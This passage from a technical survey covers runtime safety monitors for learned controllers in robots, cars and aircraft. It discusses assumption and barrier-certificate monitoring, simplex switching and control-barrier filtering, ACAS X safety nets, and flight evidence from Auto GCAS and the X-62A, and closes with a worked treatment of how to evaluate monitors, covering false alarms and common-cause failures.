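If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never estimates a lower risk than a monitor with the true model and the same imperfect sensors would. The ranges converge on the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but this doesn't guarantee that ranges learned from a finite dataset contain the true values.

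In a simulation of two robots, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences of observations, while the model with ranges almost never did. The model with ranges underestimated some risks in a simulated board game when the researchers hid part of the game's state from the learner. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method tested gave estimates far from the ideal, and the computation for a model twice that size did not finish within 12 hours.

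Each estimate took about 20 milliseconds for a model with 2,161 states, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary Markov model. A conformal monitor that estimates risk with a neural network took 1.6 milliseconds but was much less accurate. Skurka and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the monitor's design, which suits systems without random behaviour, so the comparison is weak evidence against statistical forecasts in general.

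### Checking the assumptions behind a guarantee

A forecast can be calculated perfectly from assumptions that no longer hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions themselves. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Engineers prove before the mission that it will do so safely, given six assumptions:

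- it is in a state that the proof covers
- it moves as the model predicts
- its measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a stated error
- its measured distance and heading to the pipeline are too
- it misses no obstacles
- it reports no obstacles that aren't there

Not all of these assumptions matter at once. When the vehicle reports no obstacle, the assumptions about false obstacles and the accuracy of the obstacle distance are irrelevant. When it reports one, the assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant. Engineers write this as a logical formula so that the monitor doesn't warn about an assumption that doesn't currently matter. The paper's text explains the logic correctly, but its formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles. A monitor built from that formula would stop checking for missed obstacles exactly when the vehicle reported no obstacle.

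#### Combining the confidence in several assumptions

The vehicle can't directly observe whether most of these assumptions hold, so a separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) shows how to combine these estimates. Engineers first calibrate each monitor on recorded runs, so that an assumption rated at 80% holds about 80% of the time. The simplest way to combine two ratings is then to multiply them, so 90% and 80% give 72%.

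Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact figure, 72%, if the violations are independent. If murky water tends to cause both, the true figure could be as high as 80%, so 72% is cautious. If the violations never coincide, the true figure is 70%.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a loose limit on how overconfident the product can be. Suppose each monitor's rating is within five percentage points of the truth. When the product is 95%, their theorem guarantees only a probability of at least 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% that both assumptions hold. When it is 55%, the guarantee falls to 0.50 × 0.50 = 25%. The theorem requires some independence conditions, which they found roughly true in their experiments.

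The tests used a simulated underwater vehicle and a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, with two assumptions for each. As a predictor of safety, the product had an area under the curve of 82% for the vehicle and 78% for the car, compared with 80% and 70% for the better single monitor. When assumptions were violated, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car 18%.

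Attempts to make the ratings more cautious worked for the vehicle but not for the car. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average, but its ratings above 90% became more overconfident, and those are the ratings that would lead an operator to carry on. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning and not as the final decision on safety, which seems right.

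### Testing a learned barrier function during use

Developers sometimes train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. The safety guarantee then depends on the network having learned a valid barrier function, and proving this can be very slow. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, report that a standard tool failed to finish checking an eight-layer barrier for a docking satellite within two hours. Their monitor checks only the region the satellite could reach within the horizon, using a model of its motion and limits on its thrust. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between the controller's actions.

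With a faulty 16-layer barrier, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The extra warnings reflected a real fault, so a longer horizon has benefits as well as drawbacks. But the satellite would not necessarily have gone where the fault was, even though it could have.

This check still depends on the model of the satellite's motion. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no model and judges the barrier by what happens during the run. The paper's barrier function has a low value in safe states and a value of at least 1 outside the safe region, the reverse of the usual convention in this field. If the barrier is valid, its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value, so a system that starts at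 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

#### How the evidence accumulates

As in Koutsoukos's method for combining p-values, the monitor makes a series of bets, here that the barrier's value will rise. The stake starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

1 + λ × (change in the barrier's value)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before the step. With λ = 2, a rise of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.1 and a fall of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. The monitor bets more when recent changes have been consistently upward and nothing when they have been mostly downward. It also limits λ so that the stake can't become negative.

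If the barrier is valid, these bets are fair at best, so an alarm that sounds when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of sounding falsely during the whole run. Starting from 1, the stake would need 32 wins of 10% in a row to reach 20.

The guarantee is *anytime-valid*, meaning it holds whenever engineers choose to look or stop. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this. Running 100 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time. Unlike the bets on video frames, these bets don't require successive steps to be independent, because a valid barrier limits the expected next value regardless of what has happened so far.

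The stake returns to 1 at the start of each run, so the 5% false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 100 runs, engineers could raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000, but the monitor would need more evidence before each alarm.

#### No promise about speed

The guarantee does not limit how long the monitor takes to detect an invalid barrier. A slight fault may take a long time to produce enough evidence, and a fault in states the system never visits produces none. An alarm means only that the barrier has lost its statistical support, which may happen when no accident is imminent.

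Cao and colleagues tested the speed on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They introduced faults such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe. Stopping the arm when an alarm went off reduced the number of unsafe runs to 40, with a false alarm limit of 10%. Lowering the alarm threshold early in each run reduced it to 19, but raised the false alarm limit to about 27%. No alarms went off in runs without faults, and the calculation took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

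Many of the remaining failures happened before the stake had grown enough to trigger the alarm. Under the strongest push and some of the rotated commands, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps. A direct check on the hand's distance from the edge of the box would not have to wait for evidence to build up.

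## Intervening when a limit is about to be broken

A robot arm can often stop moving when its monitor raises an alarm, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car still has to steer while it slows down. In these cases, something has to take over the controls early enough to prevent an accident without causing another.

The usual arrangement is the *simplex architecture*, in which a run-time monitor switches between the primary and backup controllers. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on upgrading control systems while they run. Sha applied the idea to aerospace in the 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity".

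The backup can be simple because it only has to keep the machine safe. A car's primary controller has to merge, overtake and find the right address, while its backup might only brake and stay in lane. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the protection again when they change the primary controller, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how that controller works. This suits developers who keep retraining their networks, but they still need to test how well each version drives because a worse one would trigger the backup more often.

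### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM International adopted the architecture for uncrewed aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017. The second edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as the active version. It is meant for functions that developers can't certify in the traditional way, including neural networks, and it has its own names for the parts:

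| Part | Name in the standard |
|---|---|
| Primary controller | Complex function |
| Run-time monitor | Safety monitor |
| Switch | RTA switch (for run-time assurance) |
| Backup controller | Recovery function |
| Program that checks incoming data | Input manager |

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if a failure of the primary controller could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all still meet the level of assurance required in aviation for such a function. The architecture reduces the work of assurance by applying that level to a few simple programs instead of a large network.

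Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. They find the conditions in which each monitor M can detect misbehaviour, and those in which each backup R can keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft may then rely on the protection only within

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

where ∪ combines sets of conditions and ∩ keeps only those that both sides share. For example, if a drone's monitors work in winds of up to 15 m/s but its backup can land it safely only in winds of up to 10 m/s, the limit is 10 m/s.

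Read literally, the formula doesn't require the monitor and backup to suit each other. A monitor for low altitude and a backup that only steers away from other aircraft might cover the same conditions but be useless together. Nagarajan and colleagues word the rule more strictly, requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* backup.

ASTM distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never break from a *trigger threshold* inside it, where the monitor switches to the backup. The backup may bring the aircraft back within the threshold, so that the primary controller can resume, or hold it safely between the threshold and the limit. If the aircraft crosses the limit, the protection has failed, so the choice of threshold depends largely on when the backup needs to take over.

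### Deciding when to switch

Hobbs and colleagues give a switching algorithm that doesn't require a formula for the safe set. At each step, perhaps ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It calculates where the primary controller's command would take the machine in one step.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point.
3. If the whole path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the backup can hold indefinitely, such as standing still, it allows the command.
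4. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command instead.

The monitor allows a command only if the backup could still rescue the machine afterwards. If the next command fails this check, the backup can therefore take over from a state where rescue is still possible. This holds only if the machine starts in a safe state and moves as the simulation predicts.

The monitor can also store the last path that passed its safety check. An unverified backup controller, even a neural network, can then propose manoeuvres. If it fails to find a safe one, the machine follows the stored path. Hobbs and colleagues note that this preserves the safety guarantee. The ASTM standard is stricter and requires the backup controller to have gone through an accepted assurance process.

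#### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop.

If the switch takes 0.3 seconds to act, and the primary controller meanwhile accelerates at 2 m/s², the car first covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² ≈ 6.1 m and reaches 20.6 m/s. It then needs 20.6²/(2 × 5) ≈ 42.4 m to stop, so the total is 48.5 m. The car's position estimate might also be wrong by 2 m, which raises the threshold to 50.5 m. If the monitor triggered the switch only when the car was 40 m away, the car would hit the wall at about 9.2 m/s (33 km/h).

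The interval between checks matters too. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car could cross the threshold just after a check and accelerate for another 0.1 seconds. Allowing for this delay gives 53.4 m.

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Each allowance makes the car safer in the worst case, but it also makes the monitor intervene sooner in ordinary cases, when the switch is quick and the position is accurate.

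### Changing the command as little as possible

Full braking is a crude response to a command that was only slightly too fast. An alternative is *active set invariance filtering*, which changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. It uses a barrier function h, which is zero or positive inside the safe set, and requires at every moment that

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here x is the machine's state, u is the command and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The inequality therefore allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe set, where h is large, but does not allow it to fall at the boundary, where h is zero.

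At each step, the filter solves an optimisation problem. It finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

and that the motors, brakes or control surfaces can actually carry out. If the desired command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone.

For the car and the wall, h is again the distance d minus the stopping distance, here v²/(2 × 5). An acceleration of a changes h at a rate of −v(1 + a/5). If engineers choose α(h) = h, the inequality becomes

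a ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

Suppose the primary controller asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² while the car is travelling at 20 m/s. Leaving out the delay and the position error, the filter would respond like this at different distances:

| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 35 m | 3.75 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 68 m | 28 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
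| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter starts to correct the command at 68 m and reaches full braking only at 40 m. With α(h) = 2h, it would start at 54 m and correct more sharply.

In this example the filter only has to pick the lower of two numbers. With steering, braking and several limits, it has to solve at every step a *quadratic program*, which is a standard type of optimisation problem.

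The command must affect how fast the barrier function h changes. If engineers used the distance to the wall as h, it would shrink by v metres a second whether the car was braking or accelerating, so the inequality would hold for every command or for none. At least one available command must also satisfy the inequality. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², no command does so at 40 m, and the optimisation has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend having a backup controller even with this method.

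In tests on a simple simulated vehicle, the filters intervened slightly earlier than switching did, because of the α term, and corrected more gradually.

| | Switching to a backup | Correcting the command |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Abrupt, and may alternate between controllers | Gradual |
| Computing | Simulate a manoeuvre or check a formula | Also calculate derivatives and solve an optimisation |
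| Verification | Engineers can check a few fixed manoeuvres in advance | Engineers must show that a safe command always exists and that the solver finds it in time |

Switching is better for a rare emergency, where an abrupt manoeuvre is acceptable and ease of verification matters most. Filtering makes more sense for a machine that spends long periods near a limit, such as an aircraft flying along the edge of restricted airspace.

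### Storing the right answers

For some networks, engineers already know the correct output for every input, so they can find the mistakes before the system enters service. *Safety nets* combine a neural network with a table of the inputs it gets wrong. The system checks the table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) studies this method for ACAS X, a planned system that advises pilots how to avoid colliding with other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a grid of encounters, but the resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could tell a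 pilot to turn towards the other aircraft.

The researchers trained networks of different shapes on two simplified, open-source versions of the system and checked each network at every point on the grid. Networks with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons gave the best balance. They reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a table corrected the rest. Together, the network and the correction table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

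Safety nets guarantee the right answer at every grid point even if the network is poor, because a worse network only needs a larger table. In this study, however, the guarantee covers only the grid points. If the grid includes encounters at 1,000 and 1,100 feet, the researchers have not checked what the network does at 1,050. Rounding the input to the nearest grid point would avoid the problem, but the advice would be for a slightly different encounter. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover the regions between points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

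The full collision-avoidance tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, so it isn't yet known how well the method scales. The method can't be applied to a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a table of the correct answers for every possible camera image. And if the designers calculated bad advice for some encounter in the table, the safety net would reproduce it.

### Evidence from flight

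#### The unconscious pilot

The best evidence for automatic intervention comes from aircraft with human pilots. On 5 May 2016 (date from Air & Space Forces Magazine), a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in this case was the unconscious pilot, with no learned controller involved.

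Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither organisation dates its count, so the current total may be higher. The system also entered service on the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

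Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the pull-ups were independent, the failure rate under the conditions tested is below about 3/1,670, or 0.2%, with 95% confidence. This is much stronger evidence than most learned controllers have.

The system also has an easier task than most monitors, with three advantages that a car avoiding a cyclist lacks. It locates the ground using GPS and a stored terrain map, as AFRL explains, so a disoriented or unconscious pilot can't cause it to misjudge where the ground is. The ground doesn't move, and the response is always the same roll and a pull of about 5 g.

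#### Learned controllers in air combat

The US Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 for testing experimental control software. In autumn 2023, learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The learned controller itself was liable to break the limits, because it was manoeuvring hard against an opponent that was often less than 2,000 feet away.

The aircraft's *safety trips* monitor more than 200 limits and return control to the human pilots if the software exceeds one. The agents had trained in billions of simulated engagements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations lacked rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added such rules before the live flights. The agents flew 21 missions without dogfighting before moving on to combat, first in defensive roles and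 later in offensive ones.

The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI during this preparation. This is encouraging evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about the safety trips, because a trip is tested only when something triggers it, and the magazine doesn't report how often a trip disengaged the software automatically.

#### A pilot who tried to break the limits

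Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested the protection more directly on the same aircraft. In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, and a program based on barrier functions kept the aircraft within them. The program passed all 14 test points over five flights. The tests did not involve a learned controller, although the aircraft can carry one.

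The program does not solve the optimisation problem described above. For an aircraft model with many variables, calculating how the backup path changes with the current state would take too much computing. The program instead simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, finds the smallest safety margin h along the way, and blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

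The constant β determines how early the program intervenes. With β = 0.1, the backup has a 5% share of the command when h is 30, 37% when h is 10, and full control when h is zero.

In one test, the altitude had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, and the program kept the aircraft between them without taking all control away from the pilot. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft into restricted airspace, and the program kept it flying parallel to the boundary. The hardest test combined a boundary, a floor and a g-force limit, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

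In several tests that counted as passes, the measured g-force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because the program limited only the command and its simple model did not capture how the aircraft would overshoot. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. The program also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

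Another drawback of the blending formula is that λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command, so a pilot who turns away from a limit has less than full control until the margin grows. In the altitude test, λ fell quickly once the pilot turned away, so this may not matter much in practice. A filter that solves the optimisation would leave a command to turn away unchanged if it satisfied the inequality.

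Fourteen tests are also too few to establish a failure rate. Even if they were independent and typical of real use, a system that failed 19% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing them all. The tests do show, as a simulation could not, that the method works on a real fighter against someone trying to defeat it.

### When no manoeuvre is safe

Every backup needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle in clear airspace for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so circling only gains time.

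If a gust or a slippery road pushes the machine out of the safe set, the backup may have no manoeuvre that stays within every limit. Designers can add a buffer so that small disturbances don't push the machine out of the set. They should also decide in advance what the backup will do if a collision becomes unavoidable, such as trying to minimise the damage.

Two limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground just as it reaches the edge of its permitted airspace. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture deals with the most critical violation first, so it might pull up and cross the airspace boundary. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both violations, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this greatly increases cost and development time.

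Having more manoeuvres to choose from makes it less likely that none will be safe. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has only one manoeuvre, whereas the related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. A common rule is to wait until only one safe manoeuvre is left and then use it. This interferes with the pilot as little as possible, but it leaves little margin for error in the model.

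#### Stopping in the wrong place

A manoeuvre that avoids one hazard can create another. Cruise's car dragged a woman along the road because it responded to a collision by pulling over. The slow backup controller on the model racing car may have caused collisions from behind. Stopping completely can also be dangerous on a level crossing, or in a motorway lane with a lorry close behind.

Designers need interventions to have what Hobbs and colleagues call *innocuity*, meaning no unacceptable side effects on the rest of the system. The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. For example, the system must not pull up during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Designers of a car could similarly forbid it to stop on a level crossing. But each exception removes the usual protection in that situation, and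 the car has to recognise the crossing before it can apply the rule.

Sometimes the least bad option is to sacrifice the machine. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German study of cargo drones that fly over unpopulated land. If a drone leaves its permitted area, the backup system ends the flight so that the drone doesn't reach a populated area. This is reasonable for a drone over empty fields but not for a passenger aircraft.

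### Intervening too often

Suppose the car's monitor returns control to the primary controller as soon as its command passes the check. The backup brakes, the car slows, and the required distance shrinks until the primary controller can resume. The primary controller then accelerates, its command fails the check, and the cycle repeats. This *chattering* wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers.

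One remedy is to use separate thresholds for switching and returning. In the wall example, the monitor might switch to the backup when the car has no distance to spare and return control only when it has 10 m to spare. Another remedy is to *latch* the backup, so that it stays in control until a stated condition holds. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other designs wait for a human to reset the system, which is safer if the primary controller is broken but strands a driverless car after a single false alarm.

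Blending and filtering avoid the sudden switch but don't necessarily eliminate the cycle, as the bobbing X-62A showed.

A monitor can also intervene when there is no need. The designers of Auto GCAS had to decide how early was too early for an automatic pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. From their responses, the designers decided that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have reacted by then.

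One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, so an overly cautious threshold could have caused more deaths than it prevented. The designers included an off switch, which made pilots trust the system more, and a setting with smaller margins for low-level flying. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift door, where a false alarm delays people by a few seconds and a missed detection may injure someone. A driverless car falls between the two, because an unnecessary stop is harmless in an empty car park but may cause a crash if the car brakes hard on a motorway.

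### Handing control to a person

ASTM allows a human to serve as the backup. This is convenient for designers because a person can handle situations nobody planned for. Experimental aircraft have long carried a safety pilot for this reason.

Handing control to a driver takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 m before it begins to slow. It needs another 40 m to stop, so the monitor would have to raise the alarm 140 m before the wall instead of 50.5 m. In the Tempe crash, Uber's operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The ASTM standard requires a backup's output to be available when the monitor selects it, a requirement that a person watching a television show cannot meet.

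People also get worse at tasks they rarely perform. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. As the primary controller improves, the human backup gets less practice, and the situations left to the human are likely to be hard.

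A better arrangement is to use an automatic backup for the first few seconds and a person after that. Nagarajan and colleagues describe such an arrangement for an autopilot based on machine learning. The backup intervenes if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe for as long as the pilot needs to take over.

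### When the backup shares the fault

None of the timing allowances helps if the car doesn't detect the wall. The monitor then simulates the backup manoeuvre as if the wall weren't there and allows the primary controller to accelerate. A filter has the same problem, since it calculates h from the same distance. This common-cause failure is probably the most serious weakness of these methods in learned systems, because such systems often make perception errors.

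The input manager in the ASTM standard is meant to keep bad data away from the monitor and backup. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with one another and with models of how they should behave. These checks are good at catching broken sensors and corrupted messages. But an object list that omits a pedestrian can have the right format and plausible values, so the input manager may need an independent sensor to detect the omission. Collins Aerospace's taxiing aircraft used GPS and inertial measurements for this purpose.

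Independent data can fail too. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and does not intervene if a supporting component has failed. This is sensible because the aircraft has a pilot, who is usually conscious and flying well. In a driverless car whose perception has failed, disabling the backup would leave nothing competent in control. The car needs a last resort that requires very little perception, such as slowing down along the last known lane with its hazard lights on, even though it may then stop somewhere dangerous.

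## Testing the monitor

A monitor and its backup controller can fail like any other part of a car, and a needless emergency stop can cause a crash. Engineers therefore have to test them together with the system they protect, and count the harm they cause as well as the harm they prevent.

### What to measure

Consider a car whose monitor checks the pedestrian detector and brakes when it finds an error. Its engineers need at least these measures:

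| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Missed detections | Share of the detector's dangerous errors that raise no alarm |
| False alarms | Alarms per hour when the detector has made no error |
| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the last moment when braking can still prevent the accident |
| Needless interventions | Times the car brakes when it would have been safe anyway |
| Harm avoided | Accidents without the monitor minus accidents with it, in the same scenarios |

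A correct alarm can still cause a needless intervention. If the detector misses a pedestrian standing well back from the road, the monitor should raise an alarm, but the car does not need to brake. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest recording how long the backup is in control and how much it changes the primary controller's commands.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, reduce such measures to three. Let S be the system's average safety score over a set of tests, and M its average score for getting on with its task:

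- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the same three measures for a driving monitor.

The results depend heavily on what engineers choose to score. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car on a city road, where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly suddenly. The researchers ran 53 simulations with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways:

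| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in each run | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors with little downside. Over whole runs, it prevented only half the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80%. The loss of availability is probably exaggerated, because the simulated car never restarted after stopping, so a single false alarm ended the run. The safety result is also uncertain, since 15% of 53 runs is only about eight accidents.

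A false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. In another of their examples, a drone that has lost its position looks for somewhere to land, and a monitor rejects sites that look dangerous. If it rejects every site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual sites, but only about a third when scored on where the drone came down, because it had sometimes rejected good sites.

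The most direct test is to replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. The comparison shows which accidents the monitor prevented and which of its interventions were unnecessary.

### Why the area under the curve is not enough

Researchers often summarise a detector by its area under the curve, which measures how reliably it ranks dangerous images above safe ones. Two very different monitors can have the same area:

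- Monitor A gives half the dangerous images a higher score than any safe image, and scores the other half no differently from safe images.
- Monitor B scores every dangerous image above three-quarters of the safe images and below the remaining quarter.

Monitors A and B both have an area under the ROC curve of 75%. Monitor A can catch half the dangers without any false alarms, while monitor B catches none until its threshold is low enough that it also rejects a quarter of the safe images. A car that can tolerate very few false alarms could use A but not B.

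Engineers also can't tell from a high area under the curve where to set the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats, including unfamiliar objects, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on examples of the threat they then tested, but engineers want monitors partly for threats they haven't foreseen. Without examples of the tested threat, tuning on ordinary images alone generally worked better than adding examples of other threats. In 116 of 864 experiments, maximising the F1 score without correcting for the rarity of errors produced a monitor that rejected every image.

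It is more informative to judge a monitor at the threshold it will actually use. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 simulated images, the network missed or misplaced the runway about 20% of the time. They tried three monitors. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the approved approach path, another checks image properties such as brightness, and the third checks the network's internal signals. Their results work out as follows:

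| Monitor | Share of the network's errors rejected | Share of its correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns. The monitors of position and image properties were hardly better than chance at finding errors, and the combination was only slightly better. This is not quite a fair test of the position monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approved path even when the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

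### How many alarms are real

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them raise a false alarm, that is 36 false alarms an hour.

Even a far better monitor can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose danger arises once in 1,000 hours, the monitor detects it 99% of the time, and false alarms come only once in 10 hours. In 1,000 hours there will be about 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones, so

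0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

of alarms are real. To make half of them real, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million checks.

Brat and Pai suggest that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable in a more safety-critical monitor. This is reasonable if each false alarm causes little disruption, but less so if people have to respond to the alarms, because after 99 false ones they may ignore the next. Similarly, the F-16 pilot expected colleagues to switch off ground-collision protection after one false pull-up.

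#### Waiting for several alarms in a row

One remedy is to act only after three consecutive alarms. If false alarms are independent and affect 0.1% of checks, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion. At 36,000 checks an hour, that happens about once in 28,000 hours.

This adds 0.2 seconds of delay, during which the car travels 4 m at 20 m/s. It also makes the car more likely to miss a brief danger. If each check independently detects the danger 90% of the time, the first three checks will all detect it only 73% of the time.

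The benefit mostly disappears if false alarms come in bursts, as they tend to on video. Suppose that 0.1% of checks still raise a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then arrive in about 3.6 bursts, averaging ten alarms each. About 81% of bursts last at least three checks, so the rule reduces needless stops only from 3.6 an hour to 2.9. Engineers should therefore measure how long false alarms last before relying on this rule.

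### When one cause defeats both

Suppose the primary controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of those failures regardless of their cause. The rate of unprotected failures is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

or one in a million hours. Now suppose that a fifth of the failures come from conditions, such as fog, that also blind the monitor. It misses all of these and 1% of the rest:

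10⁻⁴ × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 2.08 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The rate is now about 21 times higher, or one in 48,000 hours. If engineers cut the monitor's independent misses in clear weather from 1% to 0.1%, the overall rate would fall by less than 4%. Adding a sensor that works in fog would reduce it much more.

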